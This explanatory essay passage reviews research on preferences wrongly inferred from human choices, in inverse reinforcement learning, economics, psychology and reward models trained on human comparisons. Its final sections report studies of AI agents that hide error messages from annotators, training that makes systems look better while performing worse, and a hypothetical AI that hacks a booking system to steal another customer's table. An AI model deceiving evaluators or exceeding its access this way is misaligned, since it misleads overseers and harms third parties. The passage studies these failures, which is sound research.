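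Doctors' decisions raise a different problem, because a doctor often knows things that the records omit. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors always choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B for the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

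They then studied real intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Using all the recorded variables, standard IRL matched 63% of the clinicians' treatment decisions. When the researchers hid everything except the time, it matched 55%. Their own method keeps the standard IRL reward but adds a separate adjustment for each patient's stay, as small as possible, to account for whatever the data omit. This raised the match to about 90% in both cases. The adjustments were more than twice as large when the method had only the time, as expected if they measure missing information.

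The jump to 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method can fit up to 120 numbers per stay to the same decisions it then explains. Benac and colleagues also assume that the clinicians chose nearly optimally. Without that assumption, the same adjustments could represent mistakes, or differences in clinicians' habits or priorities. The method stores the missing information as a change in the reward, so anyone who read the adjustments literally would find a new set of preferences for every patient's stay. The study gives good reason to distrust rewards inferred from medical records, but it can't show that any particular one is false, because nobody knows the clinicians' true reward.

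### Pedestrians and drivers

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) compares standard IRL with a model in which people look further ahead in some situations than in others, using data from 52 people in a road-crossing task and 47 in a motorway-overtaking task. The new model predicted people's actions better, but the reward it inferred was consistent with the one from standard IRL. If short-sightedness had caused standard IRL to infer a false preference in these tasks, the two rewards should have differed. Their agreement is some evidence against an invented preference, although both models could share an error unrelated to foresight.

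*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) tries to prevent one kind of error in inferred preferences. It infers how much people driving small vehicles side by side in pairs care about features such as their position relative to their partner. A driver's choice depends on where they expect their partner to go. The researchers used the partner's actual path over the next three seconds to represent this expectation, because errors in a model's predictions could have distorted the inferred preferences.

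That removes the errors of the prediction model, but it treats drivers as if they had known exactly what their partner would do. If a driver guessed wrong, the mistake can still end up in the inferred preferences, just as the cafe walker's false belief turned into a wish for a walk. The preferences did predict the choices of new people well, scoring an average of 0.898 for pairs left out of the fitting, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers still changed several of the weights before using them to steer a vehicle, because a model fitted to single moments can't detect problems that build up over a journey, such as the pair repeatedly swapping sides.

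The largest published use of IRL, according to Rawat and Rust (2026) in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is also about travel. Google Maps fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust say the trips reveal how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The improvement is good evidence that the model helps people choose routes, but it doesn't show whether drivers who avoid a hilly road dislike hills or have never heard of the road.

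## Have economists and psychologists found them in human choice data?

Yes, and some of the evidence from economists and psychologists is stronger than anything from inverse reinforcement learning. They can give people a second version of a task, or ask them what they knew when they chose. If an inferred preference disappears when only the task or the instructions change, it was probably an artifact of the choice model.

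### Refusing a small bet

Many people would turn down a coin toss that wins them 110 dollars on heads and loses them 100 on tails. The traditional explanation comes from expected utility theory, which assumes that people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. If utility depends on total wealth and each extra dollar adds less than the one before, losing 100 dollars can matter more than gaining 110. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if this were why people refuse small bets, they would also be absurdly cautious about large ones.

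Suppose someone refuses this coin toss however rich or poor they are. Let $m(w)$ be the utility of one more dollar at wealth $w$. Each of the 110 dollars they might win is worth at least $m(w+110)$, and each of the 100 they might lose is worth at most $m(w-100)$. Since they refuse, the gain can't be worth more than the loss:

$$110\,m(w+110) \le 100\,m(w-100)$$

The value of a dollar therefore falls by at least an eleventh between these two levels of wealth, which are 210 dollars apart. It falls by at least the same fraction over each further 210 dollars. An extra dollar is then worth at most 39% as much to someone 2,100 dollars richer, and less than 0.01% as much to someone 21,000 dollars richer.

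The first 210 dollars of any winnings are worth at most $210\,m(w)$, and each further 210 dollars is worth at most 10/11 of the 210 before it, so even an infinite prize is worth no more than $2310\,m(w)$. Each further 210 dollars of losses matters at least a tenth more than the 210 before it, so losing 1,680 dollars lowers utility by at least about $2400\,m(w)$. This person would therefore refuse a coin toss that might lose them 1,680 dollars, even if the other side paid a billion. Rabin's tighter calculation gives the same result for a loss of 1,000 dollars.

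Hardly anyone is that cautious, so people must refuse the small bet for some other reason. A steeply falling value of money fits their refusals of small bets perfectly, and an analyst who had seen only small bets would have no reason to doubt it. The proof assumes that the person would refuse over a wide range of wealth, so it doesn't apply to someone who refuses only while they are poor.

*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) also describes a reply by Cox and Sadiraj, who argue that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. If people evaluate the gain or loss itself, refusing the same bet when rich and when poor involves the same small stretch of the utility curve, so the reductions in marginal utility no longer compound. Rabin suspected that people refuse the small bet because of loss aversion. If each lost dollar counts double,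 a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110 feels like risking $200 to win $110, while one between losing $1,680 and winning $10,000 still looks attractive.

Dropping expected utility doesn't by itself avoid the problem. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to the theory.

### Mistakes that look like caution

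Experimenters often measure risk aversion with a price list, a series of choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one that improves from one choice to the next. The more often someone picks the safer gamble, the more risk-averse they seem. Such studies have found more risk aversion among people with lower cognitive ability, including in a representative sample of Germans and among trainee truck drivers.

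In the 2013 working paper *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues suspected that the link between the two came from random mistakes. They wrote two lists of ten rows, and each row offered a choice between a safer and a riskier coin toss. On the first list, the safer toss paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns, and the riskier one paid 5 or an amount that rose down the list from 60 to 220. On the second, the safer toss paid 25 or 45, and the riskier one paid 5 or an amount that rose from 40 to 215. Someone who cares only about the average payment should switch to the riskier toss in row 3 of the first list and row 6 of the second.

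The table shows this effect for two people with the same attitude to risk, which is set to the average that Andersson and colleagues estimated. One makes no mistakes, and the other answers at random in a fifth of the rows.

| Expected number of safe choices | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 3 | 6 |
| Answers a fifth of the rows at random | 3.4 | 5.8 |

Random answers pull the count towards five. This makes the careless person look more cautious than the careful one on the first list and less cautious on the second. If people with lower cognitive ability make more mistakes, the two lists should show opposite relationships between cognitive ability and apparent caution.

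They have. Andersson and colleagues recruited participants from the general Danish population, measured their ability with a test of visual patterns, and used two lists of choices between safer and riskier options. People with higher ability tended to make fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.07 among 1,756 people) and more on the second (0.11 among 1,142). The reversal also appeared among the 905 people in the analysis who had completed both lists. These correlations are small, but a stable attitude to risk can't explain why they change sign.

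There could still be a small real link between ability and risk aversion. When Andersson and colleagues pooled the lists and assumed that everyone's choices were equally noisy, higher ability seemed to reduce risk aversion, though the estimate was only marginally significant. When they let the amount of noise depend on ability, the estimate halved and was no longer significant, while higher ability clearly predicted less noise. In the version published in 2016, they also conclude that ability is related to random decision making rather than to risk preferences.

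Besides carelessness, people may choose the middle of a list because options there seem more appealing, a tendency that Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) study in *Controlling for the Compromise Effect Debiases Estimates of Risk Preference Parameters*. Their estimates of risk preferences shifted when they manipulated this tendency, and stopped shifting once their model included it. If people with lower cognitive ability rely on the middle more, the Danish results would look much the same. There is therefore better evidence against a simple link between ability and caution than there is that pure randomness produced the apparent link.

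The usual formula for noise can also make it hard to tell carelessness from caution. In *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion*, Apesteguia and Ballester found that in the standard random utility model, a more risk-averse person can be more likely to pick the riskier gamble. For example, a common utility function is $u(x) = x^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where a higher $\gamma$ means more risk aversion and $\gamma = 1$ stands for the logarithm. Suppose two people with this utility function each choose between 40 crowns for certain and a coin toss that pays 5 or 60. With Boltzmann noise and $\beta = 1$, the person with $\gamma = 1$ takes the coin toss 30% of the time, and the person with $\gamma = 2$ takes it 48%.

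This happens because a higher $\gamma$ shrinks all the utilities. The gap between the two options drops from 0.84 to 0.08, so the same amount of noise makes the choice almost random. An analyst who assumed this amount of noise could mistake someone who answered almost at random for someone extremely averse to risk. Andersson and colleagues divide each gap by the range of utilities among the prizes. In this example, that restores the right order, with probabilities of 42% and 39%. Apesteguia and Ballester instead recommend letting the degree of risk aversion vary at random, and show that this avoids the problem.

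### Cautious or badly informed?

Health insurance choices allow a test outside the laboratory. Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, studied a firm with more than 50,000 employees, who chose between two health plans. Both plans gave access to the same doctors and treatments, but one was comprehensive, while the other had lower premiums and required employees to pay more of their own medical bills.

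Many employees chose the comprehensive plan even though they could have expected to save a substantial amount with the cheaper plan at little risk. A model in which everyone understands both plans can explain this only by strong risk aversion. But when Handel and Kolstad surveyed a random sample of 4,500 employees, about 20% wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. Employees also expected the cheaper plan to take more time and paperwork.

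Handel and Kolstad linked each person's answers to their choice of plan and medical claims, and compared models that included different causes. To express risk aversion in dollars, they calculated the largest loss that an average employee would accept on a coin toss that might also win $1,000. They also estimated the harm from the extra financial risk if the firm moved everyone to the cheaper plan:

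| Causes in the model | Largest acceptable loss | Harm per person from extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| Health and risk aversion | $367 | $511 |
| The same, plus inertia | $812 | $148 |
| The same, plus poor information and expected hassle | $913 | $62 |

Someone indifferent to risk would accept a loss of $1,000. Most of the apparent caution disappears in the second row, where the model allows for employees who keep the plan they had. Handel and Kolstad could estimate this inertia without the survey, by comparing new employees with existing ones. Adding the survey answers to the model removes about half of the apparent caution that remains. An employee who wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan offered better access gave up $2,267 more for it, on average, than one who knew the facts.

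The difference could affect the firm's decision. Moving everyone to the cheaper plan exposes them to more risk but also discourages unnecessary care, so it makes sense only if people respond strongly enough to prices. Under the model without information and hassle, a 1% price increase would have to reduce the use of care by at least 0.28%. With them, 0.178% is enough. A well-known American experiment had found a reduction of about 0.18%, which would make the move worthwhile only under the second model. But this assumes that the care people give up is worth nothing to them. If they value it at what they would pay for it under the cheaper plan, the thresholds rise to 0.407% and 0.258%, and the move isn't worthwhile under either model.

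The survey has weaknesses as evidence of what caused the choices. Employees took it soon after choosing a plan, and those who picked the comprehensive plan out of caution had little reason to learn about the other. Handel and Kolstad discuss this possibility and argue that it doesn't explain their results. The hassle may also be real, in which case employees who avoid it are acting on a preference, and the model's only error is classifying that preference as risk aversion. Handel and Kolstad's 2015 version again reports that these measures meaningfully change the estimates of risk preferences.

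The direction of the error is specific to this firm. If employees had been confused about the comprehensive plan instead, a model that left out their confusion could have made them seem more willing to take risks than they were.

### Different rules, or different tastes?

Transport planners want to know how much travellers would pay to save an hour. The standard model assumes that everyone trades time against money and that people differ only in how much they value each. In *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models*, Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly (2011) used a model in which some people could follow a different decision rule.

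In a Danish survey, 1,676 drivers each made eight choices between a faster trip and a cheaper one. About 14% always took the cheaper trip and 6% always took the faster one. These drivers may have followed a simple rule, perhaps because they were bored with the survey. A model that explains choices only by tastes has to infer that the first group values its time at almost nothing and the second at an enormous amount.

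In the standard model with varying tastes, drivers valued an hour at 89 crowns on average, but the median was only 28 and the standard deviation was 268. Hess and colleagues then added two hidden groups, one that always takes the cheaper trip and one that always takes the faster one. The model assigned about 7% of drivers to the first group and 3% to the second. Among the other 90%, the average was 71 crowns, the median 35 and the standard deviation 126. Adding the two groups reduced the apparent spread in tastes by more than half.

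Part of this drop is automatic, because the second set of figures leaves out the drivers in the two new groups and the spread would shrink even if those drivers did have extreme tastes. Adding the two rules also improved the fit only modestly, raising the log-likelihood by another 10 after letting tastes vary had raised it by 1,565. Most of the variation in tastes therefore remains, and only the most extreme tastes are in doubt. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that eight choices can't distinguish a driver who follows the rule "take the cheaper trip" from one who was never offered a low enough price for saving time.

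In another of their surveys, 996 British rail travellers chose between tickets that differed in time, fare, a reserved seat, wifi and flexibility. The standard model inferred a clear liking for flexible tickets. Hess and colleagues then fitted a model that allowed for some travellers choosing by elimination, going through the features in some order and discarding every ticket that wasn't the best on each. Among travellers not modelled as choosing this way, the estimated liking for flexibility fell by about four-fifths and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

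Some travellers may still want flexibility, since those who eliminate tickets may be discarding the inflexible ones. But a strict requirement among a few people would justify offering different tickets than a mild liking among everyone would. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the standard model, which in this case gave all travellers the same tastes, so some of the improvement could come from allowing two kinds of traveller.

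### A habit that looks like optimism

Psychologists fit similar models to learning. In a typical experiment, people repeatedly choose between two symbols and gradually find out which one wins more points. The standard model gives each symbol a value $Q$ and updates it after every outcome $R$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(R - Q)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how much one outcome changes the value. Many studies have fitted separate rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. Some found that people learn more from their choices when the outcome is better than expected, which psychologists have interpreted as a positivity bias. When people also see what the other symbol would have paid, and learn more from it when that is less than expected, psychologists have interpreted the combined pattern as confirmation bias.

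Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, tested the simpler explanation that people tend to repeat their earlier choices whatever the outcome. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, both symbols start with a value of zero, and $\beta$ is 2. Someone chooses one symbol twice, winning and then losing. With a learning rate of 0.5 for both outcomes, the symbol's value goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25, and the chance of choosing it again is 38%. If the learning rate for losses is only 0.2, the value ends at 0.2 and the chance is 60%. But a person who learns equally from both outcomes and has a moderate habit of repeating choices could reach 65%. A model that leaves out the habit can come close to this behaviour only with a low learning rate for losses.

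Sugawara and Katahira first confirmed this in simulations. When they fitted a model without habit to simulated people who had a habit but no learning bias, it estimated a learning bias. Likewise, a model with only habit estimated a habit in simulated people who had only a learning bias. A model with both recovered the right explanation in either case.

They then tested 143 people in an online experiment. The familiar biases appeared in the model without habit, whether people saw only the outcome of their own choice or both outcomes. When the model included habit, neither bias was statistically significant. A separate analysis that didn't assume any particular learning formula also found no evidence of biased learning.

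An earlier study by Palminteri and colleagues had considered habit as an alternative explanation and rejected it, but their model based habit on only the most recent choice. When Sugawara and Katahira applied this version to their own data, the learning biases shrank but remained significant. The biases disappeared only when habit could build up over several choices. An analyst can therefore include the right kind of cause and still infer a false one if the model gives the real cause the wrong form.

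Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed the data from Palminteri and colleagues, which had only 20 people in each version of the task. The positivity bias disappeared, but some confirmation bias remained when people saw both outcomes ($p = 0.03$). Sugawara and Katahira's conclusion that the data don't support biased learning seems too strong for that part of the experiment. In a second data set, from Niv and colleagues, 16 people had seemed to learn more from bad news than from good. Adding habit to the model left this result almost unchanged, and the estimated habit was close to zero. Biased learning is therefore not always an illusion created by leaving out habit.

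### Two learning systems, or one misunderstanding

A wrong model can also lead researchers to infer a mental process that isn't there. Psychologists often distinguish model-free learning, which repeats actions that were rewarded, from model-based learning, which plans using knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes. The standard way to tell them apart is the two-stage task. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026) used a version in which people choose between two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 80% of the time and to the other 20%. On arrival, people choose an alien, which may give them points or take some away.

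Wins after a rare flight help distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the red ship usually goes to the desert planet but this time goes to the ice planet, and the player wins points there. A model-free learner is more likely to choose the red ship again, because that choice led to points. A model-based learner is more likely to switch to the blue ship, which usually goes to the ice planet. People's choices tend to fall between these two patterns, and researchers have concluded that both systems operate in parallel.

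This conclusion assumes that a player who plans understands correctly how the game works. Suppose a player believes that some ships are lucky and improve the treasure wherever they land. After a win, this player chooses the same ship again, even if it landed somewhere it rarely goes. The player is planning from a false belief, but the standard analysis would count the choice as model-free.

*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) found that with more detailed instructions, people planned most of the time and showed little or no model-free influence. It also found that people who only plan, but misunderstand the task, can appear to use model-free learning as well. An early report of the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), describes two versions of the game, one about magic carpets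 (21 participants) and one about spaceships (24 participants). In both, a story explained the rare journeys.

The story in the instructions may have corrected a misunderstanding, or it may have made planning easier for people who would otherwise have repeated what had worked. If it made planning easier, the model-free system in the earlier experiments was real, and the story only made it less useful. The simulations show that a misunderstanding could produce the old results, but not how often it did. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, the researchers' own account of the project, supports the misunderstanding explanation more directly. It reports ample evidence that participants often form incorrect mental models of the task.

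The question matters for psychiatry, where researchers compare patients and healthy people on this task. If patients seem less model-based, they may plan less, or they may have understood the instructions less well. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, a study of post-traumatic stress disorder, used the magic-carpet story for this reason and gave participants a quiz before the task.

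### Attitudes to risk where there is no risk

Researchers are now debating the same question about the best-known findings on risk. People tend to value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payment of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than its average of $22.50. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, attributes this to probability weighting, in which people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

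In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea asked people to value lotteries that pay the contents of one box picked at random from a set. They also valued "mirrors" of these lotteries, which show the same boxes but pay their average for certain. If 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the mirror always pays $2.50. Probability weighting and other attitudes to risk should not affect a mirror's value, yet people overvalued and undervalued mirrors in much the same pattern as lotteries, and often just as strongly. People who showed this pattern most strongly with mirrors also tended to show it with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what economists call risk preference consists of mistakes people make when a task is complicated.

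Carelessness could produce such a pattern. If people knew the right value but answered at random between $0 and $25 a fifth of the time, their average answer would be $4.50 for the mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for the one worth $22.50. The same errors on lotteries would look like probability weighting.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) object in a published comment that three-quarters of Oprea's participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will value it like a lottery, so the similar valuations could come from real attitudes to risk that participants applied to mirrors by mistake. They argue that participants who answered every question correctly valued mirrors at roughly the amount the mirrors pay, but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

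That is a serious objection to the claim that probability weighting is mainly a mistake. It is less reassuring for anyone who estimates risk preferences from a whole sample, because people who misread a mirror may also misread a lottery. Excluding them creates another problem, because the quarter who remain may differ from the others in more than how well they understood the instructions. In a cleaner test, researchers would teach everyone the difference between the two tasks before they start, then check whether the pattern in the mirrors disappears.

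## Do reward models trained on human comparisons contain invented causes?

If annotators pick longer answers more often, a reward model that scores longer answers higher describes their choices correctly. As with Bob and smoking, it would be a mistake to conclude that they value length. A cause is invented only if its weight comes from a wrong assumption about how people compare answers. Theory and simulations show that such assumptions can produce invented causes in reward models. Researchers have also found that real reward models give higher scores to many features that people don't prefer, but most of these mismatches seem to come from the network or its training data, not from the choice model.

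### A vote mistaken for a utility

Annotators' choices depend on things that aren't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer B by 10. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. But a comparison records only which answer won, so a Bradley–Terry model gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B's. These scores correctly predict the vote, but if they are interpreted as utilities, they describe someone who mildly prefers A and sometimes chooses B by mistake, which is not true of any of the annotators.

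With more than two answers, the model can also get the vote wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. This follows from the same balance that produced the apparent taste for premium goods among the shop's customers. Here, it means the model must predict the right total number of wins for each answer. If annotators compare every pair equally often, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answers with the most real wins get the highest scores.

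Now add answer C, a poor imitation of B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both other answers, but B has the higher Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model scores B about 0.31 above A and predicts that B wins 58% of their comparisons, but B wins only 40%. This invented advantage appears because the developers included C in the data, even though C did not change anyone's preference between A and B. A's supporters could remove the advantage by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can have an incentive to misreport in this way.

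Here the error happens to favour the answer with the higher average utility, but a poor imitation of A would have helped A instead. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the general problem that Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. It also notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of related answers and changes as developers collect more data. The theorem assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that each answer can have its own score, so real reward models will follow Borda count only roughly.

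Hidden context is harmless when it adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to the utility of every answer, because the model still ranks answers by average utility. It does damage when an answer matters far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who need the money.

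A better choice model can't fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. In the first example, if the 40% preferred B by 1 unit instead of 10, the data would look the same, but A would have the higher average. They also note that average utility isn't always a safe goal, because it gives people with extreme preferences a lot of influence.

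They then looked for hidden context in a real data set from the AI company Anthropic. For half of its comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and for the other half they chose the less harmful one. The models never saw which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Comparisons used in training | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
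|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves penalizes harmful answers much less than the one trained on harmlessness alone, so mixing the two instructions changes what the model rewards. It is less clear that Borda count causes this change, because a model that learned the average of the two goals might also have scored some harmful answers highly for being helpful.

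### Judging the decision instead of the reward

A reward model can also be wrong about what a comparison expresses. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, since nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

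Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the decisions in it fall short of the best available. They tested this with a game about a delivery van that earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and pays small costs on the way. After learning these values, 50 people made 1,812 comparisons between clips of the van. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

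The regret model predicted the comparisons better than the total-reward model did, with an average log loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing would score 0.69. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choices people made, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing. Even the regret model therefore leaves most of the variation in these choices unexplained.

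If people judge regret and the model assumes that they judge reward, it learns something else under the name of reward. In a later paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that it learns the optimal advantage function:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the action value from the Boltzmann formula, and $V^*(s)$ is the value of acting perfectly from state $s$ onwards. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every other action. For the cafe walker, with 10 for entering the cafe and a discount rate of 0.9, it looks like this:

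| Step | True reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| From home to the corner | 0 | 0 |
| From the corner into the cafe | 10 | 0 |
| Standing still at home | 0 | −0.9 |
| Turning back at the corner | 0 | −1.9 |

Anyone who reads the last column as rewards will wrongly conclude that the walker gets nothing from the cafe, hates standing still, and hates turning back even more.

Reward models that contain invented causes can still lead to the right behaviour. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The best action in each state earns zero and every other action earns a negative reward, so the best policy is always to take the action that earns zero. This may explain why training on the wrong assumption often works well.

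Problems arise when the environment changes, as they did when roadworks sent the walker straight back home and the model still rewarded turning left. An assistant that treats the old advantages as rewards will keep recommending the usual route after that route stops leading to the cafe.

Even without a change in the environment, the model may not learn the exact advantage. If all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect any comparison. But the constant can determine whether an agent finishes its task. If walking in a circle earns even a small positive total, the agent can gain more by circling forever than by reaching its goal. If every circle has a negative total, the agent will stop as soon as possible, even in a task it should continue.

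Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small simulated grids. They compared agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the highest-scoring loop's total correctly predicted which did better. Adding clips that continue past the end of a task, where nothing more happens, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

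This matters less for chatbots at present. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that most training of language models on human feedback treats a whole answer as a single step. In that case, the two accounts of what people judge are largely the same. If the chatbot only has to pick the best next answer, the score works equally well as a reward or as an advantage.

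The difference would return if developers added up the scores over a whole conversation. Annotators might prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer because the question leads to a better answer later. A model that treats this preference as a reward for asking could encourage the chatbot to keep asking questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that training people, and in some cases just rewording the question, made their comparisons follow a chosen rule more closely. A comparison may therefore express different things depending on how developers ask for it.

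### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Like the model that wrongly inferred that the cafe walker wanted a walk, reward models usually have no variable for false beliefs. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study annotators who judge an AI system from incomplete information. In their main example, an AI agent installs software on someone's computer, and the annotator sees only a log of the agent's commands and their results. The agent can add a command that hides error messages.

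Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the computer alone is worth 0 to the annotator, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −2, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −4. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the annotator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid an error and a 90% chance that it didn't try. An empty log therefore seems to be worth 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4, so the annotator prefers it to a log with a visible error, which is worth −2.

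A standard reward model assumes that the annotator knows what happened. It therefore gives the hidden error a score of −0.4, 1.6 higher than the visible one, although the annotator would consider it 2 worse. The score accurately predicts what the annotator will approve after reading the log, but as a measure of what the annotator wants from the agent, it includes a preference for hidden errors that the annotator does not have.

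Lang and colleagues prove that if no policy both performs best and looks best to annotators, the policy learned from their feedback has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, annotators overestimate the agent's performance more than they would with the best policy. In overjustification, the agent gives up some real performance so that annotators underestimate it less. For instance, an annotator who distrusts short logs may reward the agent for printing a long one, even though they would rather not read it.

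Modelling the annotator's beliefs correctly doesn't always solve the problem. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so only the average value of the two cases can be learned from the comparisons. As with the cafe's window seats, more than one reward function fits the data, and one of them could strongly favour hiding errors. In four simulated cases, the standard method never learned the best policy. A method given the annotator's beliefs learned it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

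These annotators were simulated and had no biases apart from random noise. Some evidence suggests that real annotators are vulnerable too. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) described research on tasks where the true reward was known. Training on human feedback made the AI system look better to its evaluators while its real performance got worse. Dragan also gave a hypothetical example in which a user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The AI system hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name, and the user, who sees only the reservation, gives it a thumbs up.

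### Do the features belong to the annotators or the model?

Other researchers start from finished reward models and look for features that the models shouldn't reward. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found that biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. The models were also biased by the order of answers and by the writing styles of particular language models. Researchers have to compare the model with people to find out where such a bias comes from.

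Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made this comparison for five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers so that the two versions in each pair differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored the same pairs. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's choices.

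The results varied widely around this average, depending on the feature. The reward models ranked answers with lists higher about as often as people did, and their rankings differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs, so this preference seems to come from the annotators. The models also ranked flattering answers higher about as often as people did, though not always in the same pairs. For jargon and vagueness, their rankings differed from the majority's more than half the time, so these preferences are much harder to attribute to people.

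The network's preference for jargon may have come from its training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. But people liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs, where little else differed. In the training data, jargon may often have appeared in answers that were better for another reason, such as greater expertise, and the network may have attributed the annotators' choices to the jargon. The same problem arose in Steinhardt's drink example when the records left out the temperature. Different people judged the rewritten pairs, though, so the original annotators may simply have liked jargon more.

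If a reward model did learn to reward jargon instead of expertise, replacing Bradley–Terry with a perfect choice model wouldn't fix the error, because a network that rewards jargon and one that rewards expertise make the same predictions whenever the two appear together. Finding out which one annotators want requires comparisons between responses where jargon and expertise don't go together.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it can even have preferences from before it saw any comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had reward models score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to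 versions of "Love", while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

The ten models showed the same pattern more broadly. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, changing only the language model they started from. The gap narrowed early in training but didn't close. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and two models that other researchers had trained with a different method still had a large gap after more than 630,000.

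Both models learned from the same judgments with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so neither the annotators nor a wrong choice model can explain this gap. The most likely explanation is that the comparisons contained too little information about love and freedom to settle these preferences, so each network kept the ones it started with.

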